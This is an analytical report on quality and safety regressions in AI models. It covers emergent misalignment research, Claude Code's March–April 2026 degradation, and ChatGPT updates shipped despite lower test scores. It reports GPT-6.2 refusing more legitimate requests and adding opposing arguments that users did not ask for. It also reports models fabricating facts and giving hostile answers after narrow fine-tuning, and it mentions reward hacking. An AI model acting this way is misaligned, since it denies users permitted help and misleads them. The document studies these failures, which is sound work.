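Researchers had already found that narrow training can spread harmful behavior as well as words. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model could then also give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want, and the misalignment is emergent because it appears on subjects that the training examples never covered.

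Later researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports instead of code. They found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models.

Very little has to change inside the model. In one version, the researchers left the original weights alone and trained only one "rank-1" adapter, the smallest kind of add-on in a common method called LoRA. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers. A rank-1 adapter adds a second grid, built by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Such an adapter can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. This was enough to cause misbehavior on many subjects, which suggests that the model learned something general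 about how to behave.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) supplies rates for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers trained on risky financial data. They then tried to repair it by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. They used two steering methods, both aimed at making the model more honest. MASK, the honesty test that xAI used for Grok 4.1, was one of the measures:

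| | Before the training | After the training | With honesty steering (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest on MASK than it had been before the financial training, but it removed only about half of the misaligned answers. A developer who used steering to repair honesty, and tested only honesty, would have thought the repair was a complete success.

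A rate of 40.7% also means that most answers did not count as misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training damages the answers to some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A company might therefore be able to find the questions most at risk before it does the narrow training.

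Zhang and colleagues had less success in avoiding the damage. They varied the learning schedule to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and did not find a strong example. Other researchers have studied adding a penalty during training when the model's outputs differ too much from the original model's, to encourage it to learn the task without changing much else.

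### A verbal habit compared with harmful behavior

The goblins and emergent misalignment share an important part of their mechanism. Training a model in one setting changes its weights, which also affects its answers in other settings. Tests confined to the training setting cannot detect this. OpenAI could have confirmed that Nerdy was suitably playful without learning anything about the default personality.

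In the goblin case, the model reused words from its rewarded answers elsewhere, so OpenAI could search its data for "goblin" and delete what it found. With emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on insecure code can change a model's answers about power, which look nothing like the training examples. Searching those examples for harmful answers about power would find nothing to delete.

Emergent misalignment does not require model-written examples like those in OpenAI's loop. It can appear after a single round of training on data that people chose. The researchers who showed this used bad examples on purpose, which a company would normally avoid, but a faulty reward could still teach a model bad behavior by accident. For this reason, the training sets in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* include examples of reward hacking, in which a model uses shortcuts to earn a high score without doing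 the task properly.

The stakes were also lower than with dangerous medical advice, which can injure someone even if it is given only once. OpenAI admits that a single goblin in an answer could be "harmless, even charming". The goblins became a nuisance only through repetition, which also made them easy to notice and count. OpenAI still took about four months from the first count in November to find the reward signal behind them. A reward that slightly worsened a model's judgment would probably be harder to trace, because there would be no single word to search for.

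## Three Claude Code changes that lowered its quality, March to April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. A user describes a task, and the program reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. Each of these actions is called a tool call. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, all meant to shorten waits or save tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they count toward a subscriber's usage limit.

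None of the changes altered the model's weights, so Anthropic could undo them by restoring an old setting, correcting some code and deleting a sentence, though finding the causes took much longer. OpenAI could not fix ChatGPT's goblins this way.

### Less reasoning by default

When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Users complained that the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that this used up their usage limits. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the occasional very long wait. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product.

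So Anthropic knew it was giving up some quality, but misjudged how much users would mind. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called the new setting "a sweet spot" for most users. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort after users said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks.

A small average loss can hide a large one on hard tasks. Suppose medium effort causes no loss on the nine tenths of requests that are easy, but fails 20 percentage points more often on the rest. The average success rate then falls by only two points. Anthropic did not publish its results by difficulty, but a pattern like this would explain why a loss that looked slight in testing seemed serious to people doing complex engineering.

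### How a cost-saving change erased the model's reasoning

Because a language model keeps no memory between requests, Claude Code resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning. Processing all of that from scratch would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic caches the processed conversation. A new request can reuse the cached part as long as the text up to that point hasn't changed.

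The cache expires after a session has been idle for an hour, so Claude Code must process the full conversation again at the next message. In a reply to 6keZbCECT2uB, a Hacker News user who often left sessions idle for days, Cherny gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation. Resuming it could use a significant part of a user's limit in one message, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

Anthropic first tried advising people on social media and adding a tip to clear old conversations. It then tried removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from resumed sessions. Removing the reasoning worked best, and Anthropic shipped that version on March 26.

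Claude Code was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The cache was already lost by then, so shortening the conversation would not waste any stored work. Claude Code should then have kept all new reasoning, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning each time.

Take an invented session in which the model produces one block of reasoning per turn. The user takes a long lunch after turn 3:

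| Turn | Earlier reasoning available, as designed | Earlier reasoning available, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Turns 1 and 2 | Turns 1 and 2 |
| *Break of more than an hour* | | |
| 4 | Turn 3 | Turn 3 |
| 5 | Turns 3 and 4 | Turn 4 |
| 6 | Turns 3, 4 and 5 | Turn 5 |
| 7 | Turns 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Turn 6 |

Suppose a user asks the model to fix a failing login test. In turn 4, the model decides to edit the login code rather than a shared date function, because the billing code depends on that function. By turn 6, the edit is still in the conversation, but the reason for it is gone. The model sees what looks like a clumsy workaround in the login code and may try to clean it up by changing the date function, which would break billing.

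The bug was worse for users who sent a message while the model was in the middle of a tool call. The message started a new turn, so the model could lose its reasoning for the task it was doing. This matches the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that people had reported.

The change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper, but it probably also raised costs. Removing a block of reasoning changes the earlier text, so the stored version no longer matches and the system has to process much of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

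Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison had 11 open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected only internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tried the public version missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and shipped a fix on April 10.

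Afterwards, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

### The word limit and the ablation that exposed it

Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write a lot. Anthropic says this makes it better at hard problems, but it also uses more tokens. The company tried to reduce the wordiness through training, product changes and new instructions. One addition to Claude Code's system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

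Anthropic tested the new word-limit instructions internally for several weeks. The evaluations it chose showed no regressions, so it shipped the instructions with the new model.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. Each ablation removed one line and kept the rest, which mattered because Anthropic found that the word limits lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes. Adding the word limits alone to an older prompt might not have revealed the problem.

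One of the broader evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, four days after adding it. Testing enough lines on enough evaluations will produce a few drops of that size by chance, and measuring such a small difference reliably can take thousands of test tasks. The same drop in two models is less likely to be chance, but Anthropic did not disclose the number of tasks, the results of the other evaluations, or whether 3% meant percentage points or a share of the earlier score.

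It also did not explain why shorter messages made the code worse. The model may use the text between tool calls as working notes. It reads its earlier text before each new step, so a strict length limit could leave it with a poorer record of what it had found.

The word limits were also an overcorrection. Wordiness was a quirk of Opus 4.7, but the limits applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well.

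### Why the complaints didn't point to a cause

| Change | In effect | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Some of those who resumed a session after an hour |
| Word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new system prompt |

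A programmer who chose high effort and worked in short sessions might have noticed nothing until April 16. Another who used the default settings and returned to an old session on April 1 could have encountered two faults at once. Their accounts, read together on a forum, would look like random bad luck or the model getting worse for everyone.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. It found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first its staff could not reproduce the problems, even with evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another innocent explanation, that people had got used to the product and begun to notice its flaws.

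From April 11 to 15, none of the three changes was in effect for users who had installed the latest version. If complaints from those users stayed high during that period, something else was wrong. Nobody seems to have checked this, and Anthropic has not published daily complaint counts.

### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and to continue its ablations. It has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and it will apply model-specific instructions only to the models they were written for. Riskier changes will get broader evaluations, a soak period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and its code reviewer will get more of the surrounding code.

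The prompt controls fit their fault well, since a broader evaluation found the 3% drop. The code controls are less certain to work. Staff using the public version would often have missed the bug that cleared the reasoning, because the display change hid it there too. For the lower default effort, more testing of the same kind would not have helped, because Anthropic's tests had already detected the loss, but a gradual rollout might have shown how many users objected.

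Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. The account was a response to complaints about communication, which were at least as angry as those about quality. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the software consultant Rajesh Jethwa points out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, and says he wants companies to acknowledge problems while they are still investigating them.

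The effort change came with a notice, so LeadDev's summary that Anthropic "silently degraded" the product is unfair on that point, though fairer about what followed. When Axios asked about the complaints for its April 16 article, Anthropic pointed to a March 6 post about how to change the effort setting. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had restored the old default and fixed the clearing bug.

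### The session-log audit

The most detailed outside evidence came before Anthropic's report. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a GitHub complaint titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. Vanik posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

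The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from Vanik's logs, so one of the models in question was also the analyst. Its main finding is that Claude Code used to study the code before changing it and later did so much less:

| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
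| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes these symptoms as a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only a week of the clearing bug and none of the word limits. The timing of the interruptions fits Anthropic's account better. Most of the increase came after March 8, and interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last nine days of the logs, which overlap with the clearing bug.

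The audit attributed the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning. Claude Code stopped recording the text of that reasoning from early March, and by March 12 none of it was visible. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned, and that it cut waiting time because the system no longer had to write summaries. He suggested that Claude had misread the missing text as a lack of reasoning.

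His reply weakens the audit's claim that hiding the reasoning coincided with the loss of quality, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning got shorter in February. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the signature's length correlated almost perfectly with the text's length. Judging by signature length, the typical block had shrunk by about 67% by late February, when all the reasoning was still visible.

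Cherny offered a better explanation for a decline in February. On February 9, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. He also listed the lower default effort, but he dated that change to March 3, which is too late to explain the decline. Adaptive thinking and the new model itself are therefore more likely causes.

The audit has weaknesses. All the logs come from one demanding set of projects, and the user went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March. The sample from the good period is also small, with about 1,200 edits, estimated from the audit's percentages, compared with about 15,000 from March 8 to 23.

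Some of the audit's most striking figures are its weakest evidence. It reports that a script for catching excuses and premature stops fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behavior, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it did not exist yet. The decline in file reading is more convincing, because the logs recorded every file the model opened throughout the period.

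### What users say the report left out

Adaptive thinking is the most serious omission. A few hours after replying to the audit, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning, but its answers were correct on turns where it had reasoned deeply. Cherny said Anthropic was investigating and suggested turning off adaptive thinking in the meantime.

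Neither the default effort nor the clearing bug explains this fault. One user reported that switching adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, while another did so and still got poor results. Anthropic did not mention the fault in its April 23 report. The investigation may have been unfinished or found nothing wrong, but saying so would have answered the users who had read Cherny's comment.

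InfoQ describes two other complaints from Reddit. Users said that Claude Code handed parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. Another user said that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Both the user and Anthropic could be right, because the user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not from the line Anthropic removed. InfoQ took the success of this user's workaround as confirmation that the word limits had caused harm, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the workaround targeted five different problems and only one person judged the result. InfoQ's article includes no reply from Anthropic to either complaint.

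Many users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude reason less to save it. Anthropic denied to Axios that the effort change was related to a shortage, but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because less reasoning saves both users' time and Anthropic's computing power. The audit looked for signs of rationing by comparing times of day. After March 8, it found less reasoning in the evening and overnight than during US working hours, the reverse of what many users had expected.

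Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only in a narrow sense. It did not change the model itself, but it deliberately made the model reason less for most users, knowing the results would be slightly worse.

Outside measurements of quality add little. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives few details of the method. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those tests compare models and show almost no difference between them.

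### A removed workaround in August 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published a similar report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% at the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

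The remaining fault appeared because Anthropic removed an old fix. To write the next token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks from the most likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the system sometimes dropped that token on Google's TPU chips, and added a workaround for when the temperature was zero.

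Anthropic later found what looked like the root cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was the most probable. In a simplified example, one step sets the cutoff at the highest probability, 0.4012, but another has rounded the same token's probability to 0.400. The token then falls below a cutoff based on its own probability and is excluded.

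In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the system to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only for unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Without the workaround, these errors reached users.

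The evidence for this sequence is strong for one model, Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic confirmed the bug. Anthropic also found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

The workaround did harm when Anthropic removed it, whereas the usual danger of a narrow fix is that it breaks something else. For eight months, the workaround had prevented more errors than Anthropic knew. Anthropic had correctly explained the fault it could see. To discover the second fault in time, it would have had to test the new code without the workaround across many batch sizes and models, looking for errors that its explanation did not predict.

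After that episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Such tests could detect a misdirected request, but they would have detected the reasoning bug of March 2026 only if one of them had included a pause of more than an hour partway through a task.

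## ChatGPT updates released with known regressions, October and November 2026

Anthropic released its word limits for Claude Code after tests that showed no regressions. OpenAI, however, released three ChatGPT updates in October and November 2026 after measuring their side effects and reporting that some scores had fallen.

A lower score on a developer's own test is a measured regression, rather than a public failure like the withdrawn GPT-4o update, whose fault users ran into. No published account ties an injury, a scandal or a rollback to any of the three updates of autumn 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because wrong answers are harder for users to notice than flattery or goblins were. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never discover the error, and can't know whether the previous version would have answered correctly.

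### GPT-6 Luna and users under 18

OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on October 7. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and paying users got GPT-6 Sol, according to Infobae (2026). OpenAI's safety report for the launch, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests for users under 18. GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.734 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model it replaced. For sexual content, GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.984.

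The emotional reliance test checks whether a model's responses break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI applies stricter rules for teenagers than for adults. For example, it trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. If the scores are shares of responses that followed the rules, the share that broke them rose from 7.3% to 26.6% for emotional reliance and from 1.6% to 9.6% for sexual content.

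The reported scores come without a margin of error, but chance alone would rarely produce either gap, even with as few as 100 graded responses from each model.

OpenAI introduced its under-18 tests in August and built them from some of the hardest examples in real use, including attempts to provoke a bad response. It also tests the model without the safeguards around it, such as reminders to take a break. The scores therefore don't mean that a quarter of teenagers' emotional conversations went wrong.

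The way OpenAI graded responses may also have changed. Its August card called this section "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18", and the October card calls it "Safe Completions for Users Under 18". The comparison is sound if OpenAI graded both models the same way in October, but if the older model's score came from August, part of the drop could come from a different test.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the new models bring the advances behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, to faster and more affordable models. That explains why OpenAI launched them, but not why it accepted lower scores for teenagers.

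### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT, the watchdog group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens in August, promising stronger protections, including alerts to parents. The researchers ran their prompts before and after the August launch, so their tests are a rare outside measurement of a safety change. The tests predate the October models and therefore don't measure GPT-6 Luna.

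The researchers posed as teenagers and used more than 4,000 prompts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* explains that 390 of the prompts concerned mental health. Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of those called for a crisis response. The results for the 201 appear in Raj's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*:

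| Share of responses that mentioned | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any medical resource | 77% | 74% |

With 201 prompts, the two ten-point drops are probably real, but the three-point drop could easily be due to chance. The cause is less certain because OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's default model in August, and the drops could have come from the new model rather than the teen protections.

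OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It said alerts start about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The researchers replied that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that. They received four alerts over several weeks of testing, some hours or days late. OpenAI's objection could explain many of the missing alerts, but it doesn't affect the hotline figures, which come from ChatGPT's own responses.

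Common Sense Media is not neutral, since it sponsored a California law that will require crisis referrals and parental alerts from July 2027. But the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests. The report also includes some good results for ChatGPT for Teens, such as refusing sexual roleplay and recognizing physical danger signs in a teenager with an eating disorder.

OpenAI's August tests found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 and its predecessors for users under 18. That result can be consistent with the drop in hotline referrals because OpenAI's main safety score measures whether a response contains something its policies forbid, and a kind, sensible reply that leaves out the hotline may pass.

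### A shorter and less flattering Luna

On October 29, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT with a version meant to give more concise answers with less flattery. Free and Go users and people without an account received the new version. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their GPT-6 messages. The French edition of Tom's Guide expected the update to remove openings such as "Excellent question!". OpenAI had deliberately added phrases of this kind to GPT-5 fourteen months earlier.

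On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, the October 7 version of GPT-6 Luna averaged 3,361 characters per answer, more than twice the 1,567 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The October 29 version averaged 2,970. If OpenAI used similar settings each time, the update removed only about a fifth of the increase over GPT-5.6 Luna.

The health scores fell too, according to the figures that Infobae took from OpenAI's addendum:

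| Test (out of 100, higher is better) | October 7 version | October 29 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

HealthBench Hard uses more difficult questions, and HealthBench Professional covers work that clinicians do. MentalHealthBench covers mental health situations.

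Infobae reports a margin of error only for MentalHealthBench, where the new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the older version's score has a similar standard error, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 1.4, and the drop of 3.05 is a little more than twice that. Chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 40, so the decline is probably real. Without margins for the HealthBench scores, the smallest change, 0.8 points, is hard to interpret. All four scores fell, which makes an overall decline more likely, although the tests are too closely related to count as four independent results.

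#### Whether shorter answers explain the lower scores

HealthBench grades answers against a list of criteria, so a shorter answer could lose points simply because it says less. To correct for this, OpenAI adjusts scores for length. Under the method in its August card, an answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, and a longer one loses 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters.

If OpenAI used the same formula in October, the older version lost about 8.1 points for length and the newer one about 5.8. Their scores before the adjustment would have been about 58.5 and 54.0, a drop of around 4.5 points. The adjustment offset about half of that drop. The remaining 2.2 points suggest that the new version left out useful material along with the padding, or made more errors.

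The factual tests support the second possibility. Error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. The August card describes three sets of prompts, which would account for the six if OpenAI kept the same design:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

For each set, a language model with web access checks the answers for errors. OpenAI then reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

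Shorter answers should lower the share of answers that contain an error, because they make fewer claims. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 25 claims, about 40% of answers contain an error. Cutting answers to 22 claims at the same accuracy would lower that share to about 36%. For it to stay at 40%, the error rate per claim would have to rise to nearly 2.3%. OpenAI's figures rose for both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with an error, so the new version's shorter answers did not make up for its less accurate claims.

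OpenAI showed the sizes of these increases only in a chart, and Infobae does not report them. OpenAI also notes in its addendum that the error rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, which is the closest thing to a justification in Infobae's account. Free users' answers were less accurate than earlier in October but still more accurate than in September.

The update's main benefit, a reduction in flattery, is harder to judge than its regressions because OpenAI published weaker evidence for it. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's release note included no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction.

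OpenAI also did not publish an ablation separating the effects of the shorter answers and the plainer tone. The shorter answers seem the more likely cause of the errors, because word limits made Claude Code worse, while a plainer tone did little harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. Neither result comes from Luna, so this is a guess that only OpenAI can check.

### GPT-6.2 and requests to depart from the defaults

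On November 23, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users. It had adapted the model from GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). The improvements were large, and so was one of the losses. Clubic reports most of these results:

| OpenAI's test (higher is better) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 47.4% | 71.7% |
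| Following complex instructions | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding obscure facts on the web, at the highest reasoning setting | 54.4% | 64.5% |
| Following under-18 rules on emotional dependence | 77.1% | 94.3% |
| Following under-18 rules on eating disorders | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Following legitimate requests to depart from default behavior | 60.6% | 48.6% |

A default is what the model does unless the user asks for something else. For example, ChatGPT normally presents more than one side of a controversial topic. A student preparing for a debate may legitimately ask for only one side, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to add the opposing arguments anyway.

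Clubic gives no margins of error, but the 12-point drop probably reflects a real change. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large if OpenAI tested each model on at least 130 or so separate requests, which is a modest number for such a test.

GPT-6.2 became much better at following complicated instructions but worse at following instructions that conflict with its usual behavior. It also refused slightly more legitimate requests. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6 Sol on a test of harmful requests that combine text and pictures, except on extremism, where it did slightly worse. Factual errors fell substantially in conversations that users had flagged but stayed about the same on other factual questions, including medical, legal and financial ones.

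At least two changes could plausibly explain why GPT-6.2 became more rigid. The first is that OpenAI built the under-18 protections into its training, and a model that learns to follow its rules strictly with teenagers may also do so with adults. The second is training to refuse dangerous requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests, because they had become easier to trick into giving harmful help. GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT comes from that version of Sol, so it may have inherited some extra caution. OpenAI has not linked either change to the lower score.

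Subscribers who disliked the result could still choose GPT-6 from the menu, an option GPT-4o's users did not have when GPT-5 arrived. Keeping an old model available doesn't fix a regression, but it greatly reduces the harm to users who notice it.

#### Why Luna's and Sol's scores are separate

Someone who put the emotional reliance scores for teenagers in order of date could easily see a sharp fall in October followed by a full recovery in November. The scores belong to two different lines of models:

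| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, on the Free and Go plans | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.927 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.734 (as reported) |
| Sol, on the paid plans | GPT-6 Sol: 0.771 | GPT-6.2: 0.943 |

Luna is the cheaper model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes its August version as the smallest in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.2 to Free or Go users, including teenagers with free accounts, so that model's higher score is not evidence that OpenAI had repaired Luna.

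The scores also come from different cards, and OpenAI warned in August that such scores are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test conversations change. OpenAI also revised its published rules for model behavior between the October and November launches, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing the scores.

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists *Community safety report and new protections for teens* as published on October 30. If the new protections act outside the model, they could make Luna safer for teenagers without changing its score.

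### A release that OpenAI did cancel

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users.

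After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised that behavior problems could block a launch. It had not promised to stop every update with a lower score, which would be unworkable because nearly every new model will do worse on something if it is given enough tests. But a company that reserves the right to make exceptions needs to explain them. A few more needless refusals are acceptable in exchange for much better protection of teenagers. The case for the October 29 update is weaker, because OpenAI published falling health and factual scores but no measurement of how much flattery the update removed.

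### Arizona's lawsuit and the new Model Spec

On October 14, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's summary of the complaint, she alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT unusually agreeable and flattering, to keep users, including minors, on the platform as long as possible. The article reports no response from OpenAI.

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update partly because users had liked it in testing. This supports the claim that flattery served the company's interests, but does not show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter for that purpose. The claim of concealment looks weaker for the period after OpenAI publicly admitted that the update was sycophantic.

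OpenAI released the less flattering Luna 15 days after the lawsuit. The timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted the release, since OpenAI had been trying to reduce flattery for well over a year.

Also on October 14, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior. The spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty and transparency, human autonomy, and attention to each person's situation. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, and the model should now adapt its tone to each user's preferences. OpenAI also replaced the name "the assistant" with "GPT" to reflect the model's wider range of uses.

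Less detailed style rules may make some regressions harder to define. A tester can check an answer against a rule forbidding empty praise, but needs to know something about the user to judge whether the tone suits them. Adapting to preferences is also risky because some users prefer flattery. The new text leaves OpenAI to balance that preference against honesty.

GPT-6.2, released less than six weeks later, scored lower on following legitimate requests to depart from the defaults. This suggests that OpenAI had not yet trained the model to give users as much control as promised in the revised document. The score covers more than tone, though, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 ignores the new style policy.

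## What wider testing can catch, and what the cases cannot prove

GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6 Sol on most of the tests OpenAI published and much worse on one. An overall average would have shown only the improvement. Within a single test, gains on some questions can also hide losses on others.

### Answers that were right and became wrong

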